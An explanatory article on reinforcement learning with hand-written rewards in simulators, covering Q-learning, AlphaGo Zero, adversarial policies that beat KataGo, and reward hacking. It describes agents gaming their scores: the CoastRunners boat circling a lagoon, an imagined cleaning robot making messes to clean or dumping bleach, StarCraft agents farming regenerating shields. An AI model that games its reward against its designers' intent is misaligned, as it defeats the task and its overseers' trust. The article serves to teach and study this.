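# Reinforcement learning from a hand-written score in simulators, and how agents over-optimise that score

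## How an agent learns from a written score in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right moves, to behave in whatever way brings the highest score. It tries an action, receives a number, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that brought higher numbers. In one common form, people write the scoring rule by hand as code, and the trials take place in a simulator, a program that stands in for a game or part of the physical world and computes what happens after each action.

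Reinforcement learning from a hand-written score in a simulator has produced programs that beat the best humans at Go, simulated car racing and small-drone racing. It has also produced programs that earn many points while doing something their designers never wanted. Both results come from the same procedure, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

### The loop

The agent is the learning program. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints, and chooses an action. The simulator then computes the next situation, and the reward function, which is the scoring code, returns a number for that step, called the reward. The cycle repeats from the new situation until the game ends, the robot falls over or time runs out. One run from start to finish is an attempt (an "episode" in textbooks).

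An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, and learning means changing that rule. The policy can be a lookup table for a tiny problem, but in most current work it is a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

A good policy often has to accept a poor reward now for the sake of a better one later, so the agent does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the total reward over the rest of the attempt, with later rewards counting for less. Kevin Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula as

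G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes now, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. Because the simulator or the policy usually involves chance, the agent is, strictly speaking, trying to raise the expected return, which is the average over many attempts.

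Discounting keeps the sum finite when an attempt could go on for ever. It also favours speed. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. The designers choose γ, which affects what the agent learns. Rewards matter up to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two-legged robots in simulation. They found that 0.97 helped when the robot only had to walk at a given speed, and 0.99 helped when it had to follow a long dance.

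### A corridor of four cells

An agent moves along a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4. It starts in cell 1 and can step left or right. If it steps left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other step gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9. (This example is slightly adapted from one in Murphy's book.) A person can easily see that the agent should step right three times, but the agent has to learn this from the rewards.

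One way of doing so is Q-learning, an algorithm from around 1990 that is still in wide use. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of a situation s and an action a. The entry is an estimate of the return from taking that action in that situation and making the best choices afterwards. The corridor needs six entries, two actions in each of the three cells where there is still something to decide. All six start at 0. After each step the algorithm corrects one of them:

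new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + η × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for any action available there. The expression r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value. It adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The square bracket contains the difference between this new estimate and the old one, and the step size η (eta) sets what fraction of that difference to add to the old entry. With η = 1, the new estimate replaces the old entry. That works in a corridor where nothing is random, but when outcomes are noisier, a smaller step size averages over many tries.

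On the first attempt all entries are equal, so the agent steps at random. Suppose it goes right, left, right, right, right. The first four steps change nothing, because each earns 0 and leads to a cell whose entries are all 0, and 0 + 0.9 × 0 is 0. The fifth step, right from cell 3, earns 1 and ends the attempt. There is no next move to count, so the entry for "right from cell 3" becomes 1.

Suppose the agent goes straight to the end on its second attempt. The update for stepping right from cell 1 still gives 0, because the entries for cell 2 are still 0. But stepping right from cell 2 now leads to a cell with an entry of 1, so the update gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If the third attempt also goes straight there, the entry for stepping right from cell 1, at the start of the corridor, becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

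| | Right from cell 1 | Right from cell 2 | Right from cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After attempt 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After attempt 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After attempt 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

More training does not change these three numbers, because they are already correct. The shortest route from cell 1 brings rewards of 0, 0 and 1, which give a return of 0.81. Training also fills in the entries for stepping left, but these stay lower. For example, the entry for left from cell 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while the entry for right is 1. An agent that takes the action with the highest entry in each cell therefore walks straight to the end. With a discount factor of 1, it would have no reason to prefer the direct route, because every entry would end up at 1. An agent that stepped left could still turn round and collect the full reward later.

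The corridor also shows why the frequency of rewards matters. Its reward is sparse, so the agent gets 0 almost everywhere and learns nothing until it first reaches the last cell. Random stepping takes 12 steps on average to get there in a corridor of four cells, and 9,900 in a corridor of a hundred. A dense reward, which gives useful feedback at almost every step, can spare the agent most of this wandering. Designers are therefore tempted to reward partial progress, a practice called reward shaping, which has its own problems.

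### Trying what does not look best

Suppose the wall beside cell 1 now has a door, and stepping left through it gives a reward of 0.2 and ends the attempt. Suppose also that the agent always takes the action with the highest entry. Both entries for cell 1 start at 0, so the agent chooses its first step at random. If it steps left, the entry for "left from cell 1" becomes 0.2, while the entry for "right" stays at 0 because the agent has never tried it. The agent then leaves by the door on every later attempt and collects 0.2 each time, though it could have earned a return of 0.81.

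So the agent must sometimes take actions that it does not yet rate highly. The simplest method is called ε-greedy. With a small probability ε (epsilon), the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest entry. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes the lower-rated one on 5% of its steps. Given enough attempts, these steps eventually take the agent along the corridor, and the update rule adjusts the table's entries accordingly. Q-learning with a table has been proven to converge on the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation indefinitely and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. In practice, designers tend to lower ε as training goes on.

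Random exploration can also find behaviour the designers did not intend. If an odd sequence of actions triggers a fault in the game that earns points, the agent can find it through random tries, just as it finds the end of the corridor, and the update will raise the entries for those actions in the same way.

### The same thing with a neural network

Go has far too many possible situations for a table, and so does a robot with a camera. A neural network can estimate the table's entries instead. Policy-gradient methods take a different approach and train a network that is itself the policy. The agent makes some attempts, choosing actions according to the network's probabilities, and records the return that followed each action. The algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, written θ (theta), to make actions with high returns more probable. Apart from a discounting term, the simplest version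 of the update is θ ← θ + η × G × ∇ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability. Most versions first subtract from G the usual return for the situation, so that better-than-usual actions become more probable and worse-than-usual ones less probable. In the corridor, an attempt that takes three steps has a return of 0.81 and one that takes five has a return of 0.66, and over many attempts this difference is enough to push the network towards stepping right. The signal is noisy and the method needs many attempts, but it works well when actions are not limited to a short list of options, such as when choosing how hard to turn a motor.

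### What the programmer writes

A reward function can be short. Seo and colleagues trained two models of humanoid robot to walk at a commanded speed with a reward of fewer than ten terms, where earlier designs for such robots often had more than twenty. A simplified version, with weights made up for illustration, looks like this:

```
function reward(robot, command, action, last_action):
    score  = 2.0 * match(robot.speed, command.speed)
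    score += 1.0 * match(robot.turning, command.turning)
    score += 0.5                        # for not having fallen
    score -= 1.0 * robot.torso_tilt
    score -= 0.1 * difference(action, last_action)   # jerkiness
    return score
```

The function "match" returns a value near 1 when the two speeds agree and near 0 when they are far apart. A separate rule ends the attempt if any part of the robot other than a foot touches the ground.

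The programmer writes code that scores the agent's behaviour, and through training the agent learns the gait that collects the most reward. No line of this code specifies which leg to move first or when to bend a knee. Seo and colleagues attribute the gait mainly to the terms for speed and turning, though their full list includes a few terms for how the agent should move, such as how high to lift its feet and a penalty for letting them cross.

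People disagree about how much of this a designer should put in. Knox argues for very little in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides on reward design: "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." Knox recommends rewards whose return has a plain meaning. If the agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, the return is minus the number of steps, so the policy with the highest expected return is the one that takes the fewest steps on average. If the agent gets 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning.

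The walking reward has no such interpretation. It adds up speed, balance and smoothness using weights that somebody chose, and a total of 900 means nothing until you have watched the robot. People usually choose the weights by guessing, training an agent, looking at the result, then changing the weights and training again. In a survey that Knox reports, 92% of 24 experienced practitioners had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They stop when the behaviour looks right for one algorithm on one set of tasks, but Knox found in experiments that the reward functions that work best in one such setting can do less well in another.

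### Why the attempts happen in a simulator

Learning by trial and error takes a very large number of trials. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). A physical robot would have to run continuously for months, while its parts wore out and a person stood by to pick it up. Video games are also slow at normal speed. A standard training run on the Atari games that researchers use as a test bed takes 200 million frames, which is more than 38 days of play at 60 frames a second, not counting time for the learning itself (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, 2026).

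A simulator doesn't have to run in real time, and it can run many copies of the same scene at once. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes NVIDIA software that clones one scene containing a robot into thousands of instances on a graphics processor, so that a single policy learns from all of them together. An earlier version of the software had cut training times for complicated robot tasks from days to hours. Seo and colleagues also simulated thousands of robots in parallel, and trained a policy in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) also reports that robust policies can be trained in minutes.

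Resetting is also easy, because the simulator can stand a fallen robot up again by overwriting some numbers in memory. Mistakes don't damage any equipment, which is important because the agent learns by trying actions nobody has vetted. Taking a random action on one step in ten is harmless in a simulated car but far too dangerous in a real one. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models that write software, which can run their code in a sealed-off test environment where a crash does no damage.

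A simulator also makes the reward easier to compute. The torso-tilt line in the pseudocode needs the torso's angle. A simulator provides this exactly, along with the position and speed of everything else in the scene, so the reward code can use any of these values. On a physical robot, each one has to be estimated from sensor readings.

Agents can still learn on real hardware. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes one system that learned assembly and cable-routing tasks on real robot arms in 25 to 50 minutes, and a four-legged robot that learned to stand up and walk within an hour. But these projects had to limit the number of real trials, and they relied on automatic rewards and reliable equipment. The drawback of a simulator is that it is only a model, so the agent learns to do well in the simulator's version of physics, including its mistakes.

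### Other ways to tell an agent what to do

A hand-written reward is one of several ways to convey a task. In imitation learning, the program learns to copy behaviour that people demonstrate, so no one has to write a score. A driving system, for example, can train on records of human driving. Rudner and Toner (2021) observe in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that this method is limited by what people can demonstrate, and that machines are often built to do something faster or better than people can.

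The other main alternative is to learn the reward from human judgements. In one experiment that Rudner and Toner describe, people watched pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A program learned from several hundred of these choices to predict people's preferences, and its predictions replaced the written score. This method suits tasks that are easy to recognise but hard to define, and developers also use it to train chatbots to give answers that people like. However, the agent now optimises a model's predictions of human opinion, which can be wrong in ways that nobody can find by reading a written score.

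A written score takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and can be inspected line by line. It also doesn't limit an agent to human skill. Knox is quite critical of how researchers use rewards in practice, but still thinks this approach can lead to performance far beyond what people could demonstrate or identify through their preferences, if the problem is well posed.

### The score and the aim behind it

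The intended objective is what the designers want, even if nobody has put it into words. What they write in code is usually a proxy reward, which is easier to measure or to learn from. Rudner and Toner give the example of a robot that should move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The code might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and subtract points for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. This reward is close to the intended objective, but a robot could satisfy one without the other.

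A score can rank outcomes very differently from how people would, even when each line of its code is sensible. Knox gives the example of a self-driving car that earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. The car scores 3 if it covers four stretches and then crashes, but 0 if it stays parked, though any passenger would prefer to stay parked. Knox and several colleagues tested reward functions from published research on autonomous driving by comparing a parked car with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the crash the higher return. The researchers who designed them all knew that progress is good and crashes are bad, but the functions weighed one against the other badly.

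The learning algorithm cannot correct a mistake in the score, because the score is its only information about what the designers want. The Q-learning update uses the reward r, and the policy-gradient update uses G, which is a sum of such rewards. If crashing scores higher than parking, more training and a better algorithm will make the agent crash more reliably.

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring highly in a way that defeats the intended objective. A robot that falls on its face and scores badly has not yet learned to walk, but one that earns the walking reward while lying on the floor is reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) did much to popularise the term and listed it as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning.

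Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it can make messes to clean. They say this is a valid strategy from the agent's point of view, since the flaw is part of how its environment works. They argue that such cases have general causes and are not just individual designers' mistakes. One cause is that designers seldom have a perfect measure of the task and must use a partial one, such as the mess that the robot's camera can see.

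Over-optimisation is a closely related idea, but it describes the course of training rather than a single behaviour. Further training raises the proxy reward while the intended objective gets worse. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that the cleaning robot uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well, and so rewards it for using bleach. This could work for a while, since more scrubbing uses more bleach and leaves a cleaner office. But the easiest way to use even more is to pour it down the drain, and once the robot learns to do that, its score keeps rising while the cleaning stops. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton later used the word "overoptimization" in the title of a paper on rewards learned from data, and it applies equally well to hand-written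 rewards.

Both terms have formal definitions, which compare how two reward functions rank the same policies. In practice, researchers need a separate measurement of the intended objective, called the true reward in these experiments, to detect over-optimisation. They can't detect it from the proxy reward alone, because the proxy reward rises whether or not the agent is over-optimising.

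## Go and chess: a score taken from the rules

Most designers have to translate their aim into code, but the rules of a board game already define the aim. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. They try to surround territory and capture enemy stones by occupying every free point next to them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, so a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss captures the whole aim. Go and chess therefore show how well reinforcement learning can work when the score matches the aim, and whether a correct score is enough.

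In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, points out that DeepMind built it from fairly standard pieces, for a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end. AlphaGo first learned to predict human experts' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started from random play and learned only through self-play, training against current or earlier copies of itself. AlphaZero followed that December and used nearly the same algorithm for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

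Gerald Tesauro of IBM had already used self-play in the early 1990s to train a backgammon program called TD-Gammon. By 1993 its neural network had trained on 1.5 million games against itself and played just below the level of the best humans, according to the encyclopedia article *TD-Gammon*. In 1998 it lost to the world champion by only 8 points over 100 games. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) wrote that researchers had long regarded board games as an ideal testing ground. They are hard to play well, but he noted that a computer can easily simulate the board, the legal moves and the rules that decide the result.

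### How AlphaGo Zero learns

AlphaGo Zero's single neural network takes a board position and outputs p, a list of probabilities for the possible next moves, and v, a prediction of the result for the player whose turn it is. Since a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a v of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. There is no discounting, so a win after 300 moves is worth as much as a win after 150. The margin of victory doesn't matter either. AlphaGo tended to play safe once it was ahead and did not try to enlarge its lead (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026, *The Third Human–Machine Go Match Begins*).

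The program does not simply play the move that the network rates highest. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations on a copy of the board. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move on the path. At each step along the way, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

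Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of simulations that have included it, N is the total number of simulations for all moves in that position, and k is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high probability from the network or have been included in few simulations.

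Suppose that k is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and 80 simulations have tried it, with an average result of 0.1. It gave move B a probability of 0.1, but the 5 simulations that tried B averaged 0.3. Move A has a value of 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.17, and move B has 0.3 + 0.1 × 10/6 = 0.47, so the next simulation tries B. If B keeps doing well, it gets most of the simulations and the program plays it. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations per move in training, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

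In training the program plays both sides of every game in this way. It adds random noise to the network's probabilities so that it keeps trying unusual moves, a variety that backgammon gets from its dice. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 or −1. For every position in the game, the program stores z together with π, the share of simulations that went to each move. (In the previous section π stood for the policy; here it stands for the output of the search.) The network then trains on these records by reducing the loss

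l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. With three possible moves, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), it is 1.14, and would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if p matched π. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, so that the network doesn't fit the recorded games too closely.

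Training teaches the network to predict the winner and to suggest immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find. A better network helps the search find better moves, which become the next training targets. The method differs from Q-learning and the policy gradient because the network learns to imitate its own search, and the reward enters training through the prediction v. Beyond this reward, people supply no judgement of what makes a good move.

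### The matches

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and matched it against AlphaGo Master, a version that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported AlphaZero's matches against the champion chess program Stockfish and the champion shogi program Elmo in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

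| Program and game | Training time | Self-play games | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 3 days | 4.9 million | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (larger network) | 40 days | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
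| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | – | won 61% of games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

AlphaZero's game counts come from an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The Go run in that version was shorter than in the later one, at 34 hours and 21 million games. The nine-hour chess run used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games at once, work that would have taken a single chip about five years.

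### Why this passes human level

A program that copies experts has trouble becoming much better than they are. Silver and colleagues tested this by training a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero and played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. But human examples don't have to limit a program that goes on to learn from wins and losses. AlphaGo Master started from human games before turning to self-play, and it ended up only about 330 points behind AlphaGo Zero on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

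AlphaGo Zero also practised far more than a person could. It played 4.9 million games in three days, while someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. It probably learned less from each game than a person does. For example, it was late to understand ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn in their first lessons. But a simulator can run enough games to make up for this.

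Self-play also gives the agent an opponent at its own level. A beginner who played only against Lee Sedol would receive −1 every time and learn almost nothing, like the agent in the long corridor that never reaches the last cell. Against a copy of itself, an agent wins about half its games from the start, so it can learn even from a reward that comes only at the end. As the agent improves, so does its opponent. After 3 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's games consisted largely of greedy attempts to capture stones. After 70 hours, they involved several battles at once, and one game that Silver and colleagues published was won by half a point.

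Much of these programs' strength comes from searching during play. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone, playing whichever move it rated highest, had 3,055. By the standard Elo formula, a player that far behind wins about one game in 200,000. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. But the network makes the search efficient. AlphaZero examined 60,000 chess positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and still won a match in which it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

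All this depends on a simulator that applies the rules of Go without mistakes. A sequence of moves that wins in the search also wins on the board, and the program can look hundreds of moves ahead without accumulating errors about what those moves would do.

Few tasks outside games combine an exact score, an exact simulator and an opponent that improves with the agent. Any written score lets an agent exceed human examples, and a fast simulator can supply the practice. But a robot learning to walk has no opponent that improves along with it, and a driving simulator only approximates roads and other drivers, so plans found by searching in it would also reflect its errors. Exact scores are rare too, though proof checkers provide one for mathematics. Even in the video game Dota 2, designers who used self-play added rewards for partial progress. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, cautiously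 hoped for progress on other "structured problems" such as protein folding. The learned skill doesn't carry over even between board games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo is a free Go program that trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Without a head start, even the best professionals have little chance against it in normal play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played a three-game match against it with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game and won the other two (Kang, 2026, *Ten Years after the AlphaGo Shock*).

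Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its losses. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The adversary's first successful strategy exploited the scoring rules. When a game ends, human players agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove these before counting. KataGo trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, a version for computers that leaves every stone in place and gives a player only those empty areas that touch no enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and left stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed as well, which ended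 the game. KataGo lost its territory because of the stray stones, so the adversary won with its corner. The adversary trained with 0.13% of the compute that KataGo had used, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search.

Most human players would have judged KataGo the winner of these games, so even in Go the written score can differ from how people count. Silver and colleagues also trained AlphaGo Zero under Tromp-Taylor rules, because human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the borders, but they scored its matches under Chinese rules. Still, Wang and colleagues set KataGo to play under the rules it trained on, and passing was a blunder under those rules. After they patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

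A new adversary, trained against the patched version, exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the unpatched version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search reduced the losses only somewhat, to 82% of 50 games with a million simulations per move and 72% of another 50 with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

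The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games on a public server against a top-ranked KataGo program. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to expect to beat anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against several other strong Go programs.

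### Why the score is not at fault

These defeats are not reward hacking, because each one scores −1 for KataGo, as its designers would want. KataGo also considers the expected margin, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News*, but that cannot explain the mistake, because the patched KataGo lost by more than 100 points in sample games on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

The more likely cause is the games it learned from. Even Q-learning's guarantee depends on trying every action in every state, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and self-play visits only those that two copies of the same program reach. If neither copy can attack a ring effectively, neither gets much practice at defending one. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but practical training stops far short of that.

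The self-play win rate can reasonably be called a kind of proxy, because the designers wanted a program that beats everyone and training only rewarded it for beating itself. The remedy is to change the training games while keeping the same reward. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 simulations per move. The adversary had also learned from wins and losses, but because it trained against a single peculiar opponent, it became a player that amateurs can beat.

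The repair was narrow, however, and after further training the adversary won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the blind spot came from the way the original network builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods.

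| Defence | Simulations per move | Win rate of a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figure of 27% comes from the team's summary, *Beyond the Board*. These defences did make attacks harder. Another adversary, trained separately against the network from the nine-round defence, won 81% of games when that network ran 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Nearly all the successful attacks still involved a ring, and a human defender would hardly notice the differences between them. KataGo's developer made the same point about two of them in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. The exception was an attack in which KataGo gives away two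 stones for nothing and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

Since the transformer lost to the same trick, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make KataGo secure. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

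## CoastRunners: points that did not measure the race

In Go, the rules define who has won, so the score matches the aim. Many video games also keep a score, and researchers often use it as the reward so they don't have to write one. But a player can get a high score in a video game without doing what the game seems to be about.

CoastRunners is a browser boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained on those points.

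The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, on average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than a boat can earn by completing the course normally.

The published evidence for this famous case is thin. OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm or give the discount factor, the length of training or the raw scores. Nor does it say whether the human players were experts or beginners. The AI Incident Database entry *Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games* classes the case as a failure of specification and lists OpenAI's blog post as its only report. Repeating the experiment would also be awkward, because it came out of early work with Universe, which OpenAI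 launched with a thousand environments, including browser games. Hesse, Schulman and colleagues later wrote in *Retro Contest* that Universe ran only in real time and was often unreliable, because it read the state of a game from the screen.

The post's video establishes reward hacking, because it shows the boat circling while its score climbs. But the post doesn't report how well the agent raced at earlier stages of training, so we can't tell from it whether the agent over-optimised the score.

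### One prize against an endless trickle

Suppose, using invented numbers, that crossing the finish line earns 100 points and ends the attempt, while circling earns 1 point per step forever. After 100 steps, circling scores more than finishing. This example favours racing more than CoastRunners did, as the post mentions no reward for finishing.

With a discount factor of γ, the return from circling is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If the boat's next move would take it over the line, finishing is worth the full 100. The two returns are equal when γ = 0.99. The agent finishes if γ is lower than this, and goes back to circling if it is higher.

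Now suppose the line is 20 steps away. The prize shrinks to 100 × γ²⁰, while the boat can start circling at once.

| Discount factor γ | Return from finishing | Return from circling | Preferred behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 5 | circling |
| 0.9 | 12.2 | 10 | finishing |
| 0.95 | 35.8 | 20 | finishing |
| 0.98 | 66.8 | 50 | finishing |
| 0.99 | 81.8 | 100 | circling |
| 0.999 | 98.0 | 1,000 | circling |

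The agent prefers to race only when the discount factor γ is between about 0.885 and 0.987. At lower values the prize is too far off to count for much, and at higher values the small repeated rewards add up to more than the prize. Moving the finish line further away narrows this range, and at 37 steps or more no discount factor makes the agent race. So a designer cannot rely on tuning γ to fix a score like this one.

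The result also depends on what happens after the finish. In the table, circling wins at high discount factors because finishing ends the scoring. If a new 20-step race started after each finish, an agent with a high discount factor could collect 100 points every 20 steps, an average of 5 per step, and racing would easily beat circling.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the track. A designer might sensibly reward an agent for collecting items along a path to get it to follow the path, but if the items reappear, the agent can stay where it is and collect them again. The paper suggests that the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a course without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places. A designer who reads only the scoring code will miss this dependence on the layout.

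### Loops in other games

The same problem occurs in other games. In one set of battles based on StarCraft II, designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, some of which regenerate. According to an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, published by Dharna and colleagues, the agents avoided destroying the units, let the shields recover and then damaged them again. Many more cases, including endless loops in Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, appeared in OpenAI's *Gym Retro*, a later platform for older console games.

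Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found loops in five Atari games while testing Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, and their own extension of it. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

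These loops resemble the one in the lagoon, but they have a different cause. The CoastRunners agent earned more points than it could have by racing. The Bank Heist agent scored badly even in the game's own points, because it settled early on a small, steady reward and never found anything better, much like the agent in the first section that kept leaving by the door for 0.2. Better exploration can fix the Bank Heist problem. A later agent called MEME scored 87,793 on the game, above the human record of 82,058, according to the comparison in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023). Better exploration doesn't fix the CoastRunners problem, because it leads the agent to the lagoon.

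Bowling is closer to CoastRunners, although in Bowling the researchers introduced the fault themselves. They commonly clip every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable across games with very different scoring scales. In this version of the game, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which the agent receives as 1. Toromanoff and colleagues found that the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares because it could earn more by knocking pins down one at a time.

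### Better than which humans?

The claim that the boat scored 20% above human players depends on which players set the baseline, a problem Toromanoff and colleagues examined across the Atari games. Researchers usually report an agent's score on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human baseline from a well-known 2015 paper. Toromanoff and colleagues call this a beginner's baseline and propose using the world record instead. In Bank Heist, for example, random play scores 14, the usual human baseline is 753 and the record is 82,058.

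| Agent on Bank Heist | Score | Against the usual baseline | Against the world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from *Learnable Behavior Control* | 1,410 | 189% | 1.7% |
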